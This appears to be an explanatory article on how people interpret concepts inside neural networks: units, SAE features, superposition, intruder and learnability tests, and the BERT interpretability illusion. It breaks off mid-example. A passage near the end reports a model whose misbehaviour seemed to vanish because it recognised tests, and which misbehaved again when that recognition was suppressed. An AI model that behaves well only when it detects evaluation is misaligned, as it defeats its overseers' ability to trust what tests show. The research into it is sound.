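# How People Understand the Intermediate Concepts That Neural Networks Learn

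## What is an intermediate learned concept, and what counts as understanding one?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "car", through a long series of simple calculations. A training procedure, rather than an engineer, determines those calculations by adjusting millions of numerical weights until the outputs fit the training examples. In the process, the network comes to compute intermediate patterns that respond to some inputs and not to others. Researchers call these patterns learned concepts and use them to explain what the network does. For example, they might explain that a classifier gave the label "car" because its patterns for wheels and windows were both strongly active. Readers can understand such an explanation only as well as they understand the patterns it mentions. A body of experiments, many of them on image models, tests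 whether people understand these patterns.

### A unit that responds to wheels

An image classifier is made of layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the products and, in many networks, replaces any negative sum with zero. The list of numbers that a layer computes for one photograph is that layer's representation of the photograph. Each position in the list is a unit, also called a "neuron", or a "channel" if it has a separate value for each region of the image. A unit's value for a given photograph is its activation.

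A unit halfway through an image classifier might have an activation of 0 for a photograph of a beach, 3 for a dinner plate, 6 for a bicycle and 9 for a truck seen from the side. In the truck photograph, its activation is highest along the lower edge, where the wheels are. Detecting wheels helps the network predict training labels such as "truck" and "bicycle", although "wheel" is not itself a label. The wheel concept is intermediate because it lies between the pixels, which don't explicitly represent wheels, and the labels.

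The numbers are invented, but real networks contain units like this. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes one in a middle-to-late layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier. The unit detects cars because its weights make it highly active when window patterns appear at the top of its field and wheel patterns at the bottom. Other units in the same network respond to patterns that have no everyday name. Some detect fine detail on one side and smooth blur on the other, which tends to occur at the edge of an object in front of an out-of-focus background. Olah and colleagues had not expected such units, but found them simple once they recognized the pattern.

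### Four things that have been called a learned concept

The vocabulary is not settled. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, count several objects that researchers have called a "feature", from single neurons to the parts of a larger circuit. In experiments with people, the learned concept is usually one of these four:

- A unit, like the wheel unit above.
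- A direction, meaning a weighted sum of units. If $h$ is the representation and $v$ a list of weights of the same length, the concept's strength is $v \cdot h = v_1h_1 + \dots + v_dh_d$. Wheels might correspond to 0.8 times one unit plus 0.6 times another. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.
- A feature from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that finds a large set of directions without help from labels.
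- A cluster of inputs whose representations lie close together, say 400 photographs of wheeled things, with no particular unit or direction singled out.

All four share a further ambiguity. "The wheel feature" can mean the numbers inside the network or the wheels in the photographs. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher of cognitive science, separates the two with a distinction from that field. The vehicle is the thing in the network that represents, and the content is what it represents. Most experiments on human understanding are about content. A participant who has never heard of a unit can still work out that the photographs have wheels in common.

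Researchers also disagree about whether a feature must be interpretable to people. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reserves "feature" for a structure that corresponds to a concept people can interpret. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) prefers to define features as independent components of the model, whether or not they match human concepts. It cites adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for a person to see that still fool a network. Some researchers read these as evidence that models use patterns that mean nothing to people. The second definition is more convenient for testing human understanding, because the first makes every feature interpretable by definition and so leaves no way to test whether people can interpret features.

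### Why one unit often responds to several things

Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to more than one kind of thing, so a single unit often doesn't correspond to a single learned concept. Olah and colleagues describe a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Synthetic images computed for this unit contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which have no property in common.

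The leading explanation is superposition: a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a combination of units and letting the combinations overlap. A small example shows how this can work. Shrink the classifier's middle layer to four units and give each of six concepts its own pair:

| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
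| Cat faces | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lettering | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Water | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Trees | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog snouts | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Unit 1 now responds to wheels, cat faces and lettering, so it has no single meaning. Each concept activates a different pair of units, so no information is lost as long as only one concept appears at a time. But when two appear together, the activations can be ambiguous. A dog beside a wheel activates all four units, and so does a cat face beside a tree. Superposition therefore causes little confusion when concepts are rare and seldom appear together. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, and a space with that many dimensions can hold a vast number of directions that are almost at right angles and so interfere only slightly.

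Olah and colleagues found something close to this in the car detector. One layer of InceptionV1 has a unit for cars alone, and the next layer spreads the car pattern over several units that mostly respond to dogs. But Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis, and cite work in which polysemantic units arose even though there were enough units for each concept to have its own. Bereska and Gavves list other possible causes, including random noise during training, which can favour redundant copies of a concept across several units. Another is that a network's directions are distinct but do not line up with its units.

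### How a sparse autoencoder separates the mixture

An SAE takes the representation $h$, computes a longer list $z$ of feature values, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild $h$ from $z$. The rebuilding step is a sum: each feature has a direction in a dictionary $D$, and the SAE multiplies each direction by the feature's value and adds up the results. In the standard version that Barez and colleagues describe, training minimises

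$$\lVert h - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the total size of the feature values, which pushes the SAE to reconstruct each input from few features. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term.

A working SAE for the four-unit layer can be written by hand. Its dictionary holds the six rows of the table. The wheel feature's value is the sum of the activations of units 1 and 2, minus 1, with negative results set to zero. A photograph of a wheel gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, a cat face gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and the other four concepts also give zero. The wheel feature therefore responds to only one of the six concepts, unlike the polysemantic unit 1. But when a dog appears beside the wheel, the same calculation sets all six features to 1 and reconstructs the representation at three times its true size, because an SAE,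 like superposition, depends on sparsity in the data.

Researchers first applied SAEs widely to language models, and *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) is one of the works that extended the method to images. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) worked at a larger scale than the toy example. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, they trained SAEs with 7,680 features, ten for every unit, on most of the vision models they studied, and allowed 38 features to be active for each image patch.

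SAE features are often much easier to name than units, but they also have faults. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes three. In feature splitting, the dictionary has features for narrow cases, such as bicycle wheels and truck wheels, but none for wheels in general. In absorption, a more specific feature takes over some of a general feature's cases, so a wheel feature might stay at zero for bicycles. In composition, one feature combines two independent properties, such as "red triangle" instead of separate features for "red" and "triangle". Absorption matters most for human understanding, because a person who has correctly learned that a feature is about wheels will still wrongly expect it to activate for bicycles. A dictionary that reconstructs the representation well is a workable description of it, but Joshi and colleagues point out that it may not be the only one.

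### Two definitions of a concept

Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020), in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, gave a definition that covers units, directions, SAE features and clusters alike. Take any learned function $\phi$ that answers yes (1) or no (0) for each possible input $x$. The concept is the set of inputs for which the answer is yes:

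$$\mathcal{X}_c = \{x : \phi_c(x) = 1\}.$$

For a cluster, $\phi$ indicates whether an image belongs to it. For a unit, $\phi$ indicates whether the activation exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 5, the wheel unit's concept contains the bicycle and the truck. With a threshold of 2, it also contains the dinner plate, and the label "wheels" no longer quite fits. The threshold is therefore part of the concept, although explanations rarely mention it.

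This definition does not require the set to make sense to anyone or to have a name. Even an arbitrary collection of photographs qualifies. This makes the definition useful for experiments, because researchers can measure whether people understand a given set instead of assuming that they do.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, instead define a concept by its use, as a unit of knowledge. It is knowledge because it helps to solve a task, and a unit because it is minimal, with irrelevant information removed. In their example, someone who has learned what a beak is can use it to identify birds. To apply this definition, they require that a concept transfer to another agent and improve that agent's performance, and they represent each concept as a direction with as few non-zero weights as possible. In their study, the learners were first another AI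 system and then four chess grandmasters.

The two definitions give different results in real cases. Laina and colleagues' definition counts a cluster of blurry photographs as a concept, while Schut and colleagues' definition would count it only if it were useful for something. The definitions also set different standards for understanding. Under the set definition, a person understands the wheel concept when they can tell members from non-members, including cases near the threshold. Under the transfer definition, a person understands it when they can use it to do something they couldn't do before, even if they would misclassify the dinner plate.

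### What people see as evidence

Participants in these experiments see evidence of what a unit or feature responds to, not the network's weights. This evidence is usually of two kinds. Exemplars are real inputs that activate the unit or feature strongly, such as the nine photographs in a large collection that activate it most. A feature visualization is a synthetic image, made by a program that starts from some initial image and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the activation until it is about as high as possible.

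Olah and colleagues argue that feature visualizations and exemplars complement each other. Everything in a feature visualization is there because it raised the activation, so the image shows what causes the unit to respond. If the wheel unit's exemplars all show wheels on asphalt, the visualization can indicate whether the asphalt matters. Exemplars show which real inputs activate the unit, and they can reveal a second kind of thing that it responds to. However, they come from the top of the activation range, so they provide little information about weaker responses, such as the dinner plate's activation of 3. Visualizations can look very odd; the one for a dog-head unit in InceptionV1 has a geometry that no dog could have. Colin and colleagues gave their participants both, along with heatmaps that marked where in each photograph the feature was active.

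### The tests that stand in for understanding

Researchers test whether people understand a concept by giving them a task and scoring the result, because people's own sense of their understanding can be wrong. Colin and colleagues found that participants' confidence was a poor guide to how well they had interpreted a model's features. There are six main types of task, and people can score well on any of them without fully understanding the concept.

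| Test | What the person does with the wheel unit | What a good score can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise members (learnability, intruder test) | Studies some exemplars, then picks the new photograph that belongs, or finds the one that does not | The person may rely on another cue, such as roads, or may only have ruled out the wrong answer |
| Describe (describability, semanticity) | Writes a short description, or sorts new photographs by someone else's | "Vehicles" may do as well as "wheels" if the alternatives are easy |
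| Point (localizability) | Clicks where the unit is active in a new photograph | The right place does not settle the property: roundness, spokes or rubber |
| Manipulate | Changes a photograph so that the activation falls, for instance by painting out the wheels | One change that works says little about what else the unit responds to |
| Predict the model (simulatability) | Reads an explanation and guesses the classifier's output | Anyone can see that the photograph shows a car |
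| Apply to a new task | Uses the concept to solve a problem of their own | The improvement may come from practice, or from a neighbouring idea that the network does not use |

People can have one of these abilities without another. Laina and colleagues separate learnability, where people see examples, from describability, where they see only a phrase, because a set of images can be clearly coherent but hard to describe briefly. Colin and colleagues similarly note that a feature can be active in a predictable place but hard to describe, or easy to name but hard to find in an image.

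A good description of a feature does not show what the feature does inside the network. Joshi and colleagues note that a label that predicts when a feature is active establishes only a correlation, and that testing the feature's causal role requires an intervention. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) found no consistent way to judge from a description alone whether a feature would behave as expected.

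### Chance level and forced choice

Any score needs to be compared with the chance level, which is how often a person would be right by guessing. This is simplest in a forced-choice task, where the person must pick one of a fixed set of answers. A guesser is right half the time with two options, and one time in five in an intruder test with five items.

In the learnability test by Laina and colleagues, for example, a participant sees ten images from a concept and two new ones in random order, one from the concept and one from outside it, and has to say which belongs. The concept's score is the share of correct answers. Each concept had 20 such tasks with three participants per task, giving 60 answers. Guessing would produce 30 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of about 4 if the answers are independent, so a score below roughly 63 per cent is hard to tell from guessing.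 The difficulty also depends on the wrong option. If the concept is wheeled things, a truck is easy to pick out next to a random photograph. People did much worse when Laina and colleagues drew the wrong option from the most similar other cluster.

The baseline in a two-way forced choice can be higher than 50 per cent. Colin and colleagues tested a widely used version, in which participants see images that activate a unit strongly and images that activate it least, and then choose which of two new images activates it strongly. They replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, number 25,000 out of 50,000, which give almost no information about the unit. Accuracy was still 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32, because participants could work out what the unit was not about and eliminate an answer. These baselines reverse the order of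 the two models in an earlier study by Zimmermann and colleagues. ResNet-50 scored higher in that study, 83 per cent to 80, but it was only 23 points above its baseline, while ViT-B/32 was about 27 points above its own.

When a task has no fixed options, participants can't answer by elimination, but researchers have to construct the chance level. For clicks, Colin and colleagues rank every pixel by how active the feature is there and give a score of 0.5 to a click on a pixel of average activation. This score is a convention, and by their formula a random clicker would score below 0.5 when a feature is concentrated in a small area. For written descriptions, they use a model trained on images and captions to measure how closely the text matches the feature's exemplars. The baseline is the average match between descriptions and images that belong to different features. It was 0.19, while real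 scores ran from 0.13 to 0.35.

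## Why does explaining a deep model depend on how people understand its concepts?

A reader of a concept-based explanation wants to learn something about the model, for instance that a classifier chose the label "truck" because of the wheels, not the road. Four steps lead to that conclusion. First, the network computes an activation. A method then isolates a learned concept by picking out a unit, a direction or an SAE feature. Next, someone attaches evidence or a name to the concept, such as nine exemplars or the word "wheels". Finally, a reader uses the evidence or the name to conclude something about the model. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) similarly divide the work into decomposing a network into parts, describing what the parts do and validating the descriptions.

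Researchers can check the activation and, to a degree, the isolated concept by measuring the network. The name and the conclusion depend on how people interpret the evidence, so an explanation can mislead even when every number in it is right.

### How each step can fail while the others hold

A network can compute an activation that tracks a property but hardly use it. In 2017 Radford and colleagues found a unit that tracked sentiment in a network trained to predict text. Donnelly and Roegiest later switched the unit off, and the network could still detect and label sentiment almost as well as before. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) cites this result as a warning about single units. The name "sentiment neuron" described the unit's activity well enough, but it could mislead people into thinking that the network depended on the unit.

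A method can also isolate a concept that the network never learned. One common method trains a probe, a separate classifier that uses the network's representation to predict a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, point out that a sufficiently powerful probe can memorise the answers whatever network it reads from, so its accuracy may mostly reflect the probe itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which brain scans, analysed with the standard statistics of the time, appeared to show a dead salmon responding to human emotions. In the paper's similar test, a probe trained on a copy of the language model BERT with random weights could still predict, with some accuracy, whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. The paper also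 cites work in which SAEs found apparently interpretable features in untrained networks. Because the inputs have structure of their own, people might describe such a feature's exemplars correctly and still be wrong to think that the network had learned anything.

People can misname a unit even when the unit is real and its activation matters. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a model translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. Spanish requires a gender, and one neuron causes the model to choose the masculine. Suppose that in the training data all doctors are men and all men are doctors. The neuron then fits the names "doctor" and "male" equally well. If it detects doctors, the model is inferring gender from profession, which is a bias, but if it detects men, it is only marking grammatical gender. The training data can't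 show which name is right, but a few sentences about female doctors or male nurses could.

Even when all this succeeds, the reader can still draw the wrong conclusion. Someone who knows that a unit detects wheels may predict that the network will no longer label a truck correctly if its wheels are hidden, when in fact the windows and lettering are enough. Leavitt and Morcos describe related experiments on saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to the output. In 2017, Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that these maps did not help people predict the behaviour of a model that answered questions about images. In 2020, Alqaraawi and colleagues found only a weak improvement with an image classifier. The maps may be partly at fault, since many of them barely changed when other researchers replaced the network's weights with random ones. Colin and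 colleagues' participants had misplaced confidence in features of the image model DINOv2, which suggests that readers may not notice when they are wrong.

### The interpretability illusion for BERT

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how convincing a wrong name can be. They began by looking for what a BERT neuron's exemplar sentences had in common.

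Researchers ran one model on three datasets and looked at which sentences most activated neuron 221 in its last layer. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. Among 58,645 Wikipedia sentences from a question-answering dataset, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In a sample of 198,085 sentences from online novels, the top sentences described characters taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Someone who had seen only one dataset would have had a clear and well-supported name for the neuron, but the name would have depended on which dataset they saw.

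To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues added a fourth dataset of 203,736 random Wikipedia sentences, which brought the total to 624,712. They represented each sentence by 768 numbers from BERT's last layer. For each direction, which was either a single neuron or random, they kept the ten sentences from each dataset that activated it most strongly. Two annotators looked at each set of ten and recorded any pattern. They knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were the top ten for a direction or a random draw.

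| Source of the ten sentences | Number annotated | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Average number of sentences that fit the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
| A random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| A random draw | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

The patterns were real in the sense that annotators agreed on them and seldom agreed on any in randomly drawn sentences. But they changed with the data, and a neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, which is a problem for the procedure because there is no special reason to think that BERT uses a random direction. The comparison between neurons and random directions is rough, with only five to eight sets of neuron sentences per dataset. But both produced patterns so much more often than randomly drawn sentences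 did that the small samples don't affect that result.

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. One is that each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's representation space. A linear classifier could predict with high accuracy which dataset a sentence came from, using only the sentence's representation.

Another cause is that similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences at the far end of any direction are likely to resemble one another. They can therefore share a theme that isn't what the direction means. Similarly, the easternmost towns in England are mostly on or near the coast of East Anglia, and those in Italy are in the heel, among olive groves, but "east" doesn't mean "North Sea resort" or "olives". To test this explanation, the researchers compared how similar the top ten sentences were to one another with how similar each was to its nearest neighbours in the whole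 space. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the two distributions averaged 0.026 for sets with a pattern and 0.010 for sets without one. The difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0004), though both values are close to 0.

The remaining cause is the annotators. One found an average of 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6, so some of the patterns probably depended more on the annotator than on the sentences.

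Some directions in BERT do have a consistent meaning. The researchers sorted sentences into five groups by activation and counted how often each of 915 common words or symbols appeared in each group. The count rose or fell steadily for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs within a single dataset, and for 1.9 per cent in all four datasets. Chance would produce a steady trend in one dataset 1.7 per cent of the time and in all four almost never. A list of ten top sentences is a poor way to find these directions, and the researchers recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets.

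These results concern one early language model, and mostly its last layer. A later case suggests that the problem can also affect SAE features, not only neurons. Lee and colleagues cite work from 2024 on a "refusal" feature that an SAE had found in chat-formatted text. The feature failed to generalise when the same model processed ordinary web text.

### Testing with people and without them

If names can fail in this way, someone has to test them, and the tests differ greatly in cost. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human. They distinguish three levels of evaluation:

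- *Application-grounded* evaluation uses real people and real tasks. To test an explanation meant for diagnosis, researchers have doctors make diagnoses with it and count the errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest a demanding baseline, which is how well people do the task with explanations written by other people.
- *Human-grounded* evaluation uses real people and simplified tasks. Lay participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation, or say what would have to change in the input to change the output. These experiments are cheaper, and they can isolate one factor, such as time pressure.
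- *Functionally-grounded* evaluation uses no people. It scores a formal property that stands in for interpretability, such as how few features an explanation uses.

Most tests in which people recognise, describe or locate a learned concept are human-grounded. Schut and colleagues' work with chess grandmasters comes closer to a real application. The reconstruction error and sparsity of an SAE are functional measures, which Doshi-Velez and Kim consider most appropriate after experiments with people have validated them. When they wrote, researchers did not yet know how well results at one level predict results at another.

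*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes a year of SAE research in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team mainly tracked reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity, a functional measure that had not been validated. The error fell, but nobody could say how much the improvement mattered. The team learned more by trying SAEs on concrete tasks. For example, it had expected a classifier built from a few SAE features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this mostly turned out to be false. Testing a classifier's accuracy doesn't involve people interpreting its features, so it can't show whether people understand them either.

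### Stating a claim so that it can turn out false

Leavitt and Morcos argue that interpretability research too often relies on striking pictures and intuition, and they ask for falsifiable hypotheses, meaning claims that some possible result would contradict. They illustrate this by improving one claim in stages. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of the network's function" cannot be falsified, because "foundation" has no definite meaning. "We should find feature-selective neurons" can be falsified, but it could also be true of a network whose output doesn't depend on those neurons. A better version is that accuracy will drop when researchers switch the neurons off.

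The strongest explanation names both the feature and a rival explanation. For example, if single neurons matter, switching off the ones that respond to curves should reduce accuracy on images of round objects, and the drop should be larger for more selective neurons. If the network instead represents curves across many neurons, removing their combined direction should reduce accuracy more than removing single neurons.

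Lee and colleagues add that claims should be reproducible and predictive. The same mechanism should appear across runs and when the data changes, and researchers should be able to use the claims to predict failures nobody has seen yet. In their view, many current claims fall short. Intervening on a feature often changes several behaviours at once or works on one input but not on a similar one, and several features may seem to control the same behaviour.

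Claims about what readers understand should also be falsifiable. Leavitt and Morcos list the lack of controlled experiments with people among the field's main obstacles, and ask researchers to verify that methods meant to inform people do so. "People understand the wheel unit" is too vague to be proven false, unlike the claim that people who have seen nine exemplars will identify the more strongly activating of two new photographs more often than people who have seen uninformative images.

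### Could explanations do without human understanding?

Some researchers would judge an explanation only by whether it is causally correct. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this view precise. It defines an explanation as a surrogate, a simpler model that answers questions about the network such as "What would the output be if this unit were forced to zero?" Researchers choose a distribution of questions $\mu$, a set of permitted explanations $\mathcal{E}$ and a measure $D$ of how much the surrogate's answers differ from the network's. The definition doesn't require that a person can understand the surrogate, so a causal graph with a million nodes could score perfectly. Leaving out this requirement has an advantage, because human pattern-finding contributed to the BERT illusion. It also fits Bereska and Gavves' expectation that features may become more abstract and less like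 human concepts as models surpass human abilities.

But several explanations often fit the results of causal tests. Networks contain redundant pathways, each sufficient for the same behaviour, and the paper itself treats this as a central difficulty. Researchers also disagree about when a causal method has failed. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that interventions on a direction can create illusions of their own. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argues that their definition of an illusion also rules out intuitive and desirable explanations, and that the practical examples were artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the method.

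The choice of questions in $\mu$ also depends on what people want to know, and an explanation cannot include everything. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) offers a proof that four conditions cannot all hold at once: a complex environment, good performance, an explanation that people can interpret, and complete faithfulness to the system's behaviour. It concludes that explanations should cover the parts of the behaviour that matter for the application. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes the same tension from the user's side, as a choice between faithful explanations that no one can use and user-friendly ones that are only weakly connected to what the model did. On either account, a causally correct explanation meant for people still has to be tested with its readers.

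Another proposal is to have software or other AI systems interpret the model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives an example that comes close. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0 per cent, apparently because the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They didn't have to follow the model's computation in detail, but the conclusion that the subtraction revealed hidden misbehaviour depends on what the direction represents. If the direction also carried general caution, subtracting it could have caused some of the misbehaviour. To rule that out, a person or a reliable automatic check would have to establish what else the direction affects.

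Language models can also write and judge descriptions of features, which removes much of the human labour. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critical forum essay, warns that when one model puts another's activations into words, it can describe thinking that did not occur. People who rely on these descriptions then need a way to check them against the network.

How much human understanding matters also depends on what the explanation is for, and researchers' stated aims have diverged. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic, the company he heads, and the wider field were trying to build the equivalent of a precise MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, told Wiblin in an interview that September that he saw no path to deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are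 thinking. By December his team had turned to problems where it could measure progress with objective tasks. One commenter objected that important discoveries usually come from curiosity and that nobody can plan them around a measurable goal.

For the scan, human understanding is the goal, but for a measurable task it is a means to an end and sometimes unnecessary. Doshi-Velez and Kim had already named systems that need no explanation, such as postal code sorting, because errors have no serious consequences or because long experience justifies trust. They thought explanations were necessary when the formal statement of the problem is incomplete, for example when nobody can list all the ways a system might fail. A person then has to look at what the model has learned and recognise a problem that no test was written to find.

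## Can people tell which examples belong to a learned concept?

Someone who understands a concept should at least be able to tell its members from other things. Researchers have tested this mostly with intruder tests and learnability tests. In both, the score depends heavily on which non-members the researchers choose.

### The intruder test

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced the intruder test for topic models, which are simpler than deep networks and find themes in a collection of documents without labels. A topic is a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, and the model treats every document as a mixture of topics. Researchers usually judged these models by held-out likelihood, the probability a model assigns to the words of documents it was not trained on. They mostly assumed that the topics made sense to people.

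To test that assumption, Chang and colleagues took the five most probable words in a topic and added an intruder, a word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another. They chose a word that was probable elsewhere so that people would not reject it simply because it was rare. Participants saw the six words in random order and picked the one that did not belong. In the set "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", the intruder is obviously "apple". If a topic has no common theme, people can only guess, and one guess in six will be right. The topic's score is the share of participants who find the intruder.

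Wrong answers can also be informative. One topic learned from *New York Times* articles included the words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight participants chose "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had put it in the topic. They had grasped the political theme, and their answers revealed a word that did not fit it.

Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, on 8,447 newspaper articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. The correlated topic model, which allows for topics that tend to occur together, usually predicted new documents best. With 150 topics, it ranked the words that occurred in new Wikipedia articles 852nd on average out of 15,273 vocabulary words, compared with 930th for latent Dirichlet allocation, a simpler and more widely used model. Yet people did worst on the correlated model's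 topics, and across all the models, their scores tended to fall as prediction improved. In another test, participants read the opening of a document and picked out which of four topics the model had not assigned to it. They did not agree more with the models that predicted better.

These results suggest that researchers can't infer from a model's statistical fit that people will understand its parts. They don't prove that better prediction makes topics harder to understand, because models with more topics often predicted better but also had narrower topics. Chang and colleagues add that the correlated model's intruders may have come from closely related topics, which would have made its test harder.

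### The same information in different directions

Three years later, *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding* (Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell, 2012) applied the test to word embeddings. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers computed from the contexts in which the word appears in a large body of text. Each position in the list, called a dimension, is comparable to a unit in a network. The researchers showed people the five words with the highest values on a dimension, plus one word that ranked in the bottom half on that dimension but in the top tenth on another.

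They compared two ways of computing the dimensions. Singular value decomposition (SVD) packs as much information as possible into a few dimensions, so every word has a value on every dimension. Non-negative sparse embedding minimises the same two quantities as the SAE described earlier, but does not allow negative values. It used only about 29 of its 300 dimensions for the average word.

Three people judged each set of words, and the majority answer counted. With 300 dimensions, they found the intruder in 92.3 per cent of the sets from the sparse embedding and 46.3 per cent of those from SVD. Random guessing would produce a correct majority only about 7 per cent of the time. The two embeddings had reproduced human judgements of word similarity about equally well, and the researchers had computed the sparse one from SVD output, so it could not contain more information. The results differed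 because the two methods divided the information among their dimensions differently. Similarly, a network whose units make no sense to people may still represent concepts that they would recognise along other directions.

Some of the intruders may have been easy to spot, though. One set from a larger sparse embedding contained "bathroom", "closet", "attic", "balcony", "quickly" and "toilet". A participant could reject "quickly" as the only adverb without noticing that the other words are parts of a house. Later researchers have used intruder tests on concepts from text classifiers, as in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), and on image concepts, where participants can similarly pick out the intruder by its appearance alone.

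### Learning a cluster from ten photographs

In an intruder test, people can compare all the items with one another and never have to judge a new one. In the learnability test, they see ten images from a cluster and must generalise from them to choose which of two new images belongs to it. Laina and colleagues call the average accuracy of these choices the cluster's semantic coherence.

The clusters came from two methods that learn from unlabeled images, both state of the art in 2020. SeLa trains a network while sorting the images into clusters. MoCo learns a representation in which similar images lie close together, which the researchers then clustered with a standard algorithm. In both cases, the training photographs of ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 human-made labels, were sorted into 3,000 clusters.

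Laina and colleagues wanted to know whether people could learn clusters that did not match those labels. They measured the match by purity:

$$\Pi = 1 - \frac{H}{\log 1000},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the labels in the cluster, a measure of how mixed they are. If all the images in a cluster share one label, the purity is 1. If two labels are equally common, it is 0.90, and it falls to about 0.5 when 32 labels are equally common. A cluster in the lowest band tested, from 0.3 to 0.4, is as mixed as one with between 63 and 126 equally common labels.

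The researchers sampled ten clusters from each band and collected 600 answers for each score. In one version of the test, the wrong option was a random image from outside the cluster. In the other, it came from the cluster whose average representation was closest to the original cluster's. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and guessing would produce 50.

| Purity | SeLa, random non-member | SeLa, similar non-member | MoCo, random non-member | MoCo, similar non-member |
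|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 71.8 | 55.3 | 89.8 | 56.8 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 94.2 | 60.0 | 93.8 | 63.2 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 97.2 | 71.8 | 96.5 | 62.5 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 99.7 | 63.2 | 98.8 | 64.7 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 98.0 | 65.3 | 100.0 | 63.5 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 99.8 | 63.8 | 99.5 | 64.3 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 98.8 | 72.2 | 99.2 | 74.8 |

When the non-members were chosen at random, people learned most clusters almost perfectly. For clusters with a purity of 0.5 or higher, their accuracy was close to the 99.0 per cent they reached on 20 of ImageNet's own categories. So a cluster can contain dozens of labels and still make sense to people. One SeLa cluster consists of photographs of babies, but ImageNet has no label for babies, and the most frequent label in the cluster is "bassinet". Both methods also grouped dogs more by fur, colour, activity or surroundings than by breed, whereas ImageNet has labels for many breeds. A cluster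 of dogs playing on grass would therefore have low purity, but most people would recognise it at once. Accuracy fell clearly only in the lowest purity band, where many clusters consisted of blurry or grainy photographs.

When the wrong option came from the most similar cluster, accuracy fell to between 55 and 75 per cent. The ten example images were of the same kind in both versions, so the change in the wrong option caused the drop. People had usually understood the broad theme of a cluster but not what distinguished it from the most similar cluster.

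### One concept, three scores

A pair of SeLa clusters shows how this happens. ImageNet has a single label for volleyball, but SeLa separated beach volleyball from indoor volleyball. Suppose researchers collect 60 answers in a hypothetical test of the beach cluster. Half come from participants who noticed the beach in the ten example photographs, and half from participants who noticed only the volleyball.

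| Where the wrong option comes from | Correct answers from the 30 who noticed the beach | Correct answers from the 30 who noticed only volleyball | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random image, such as a snow leopard | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| The indoor volleyball cluster | 30 | 15 | 75% |
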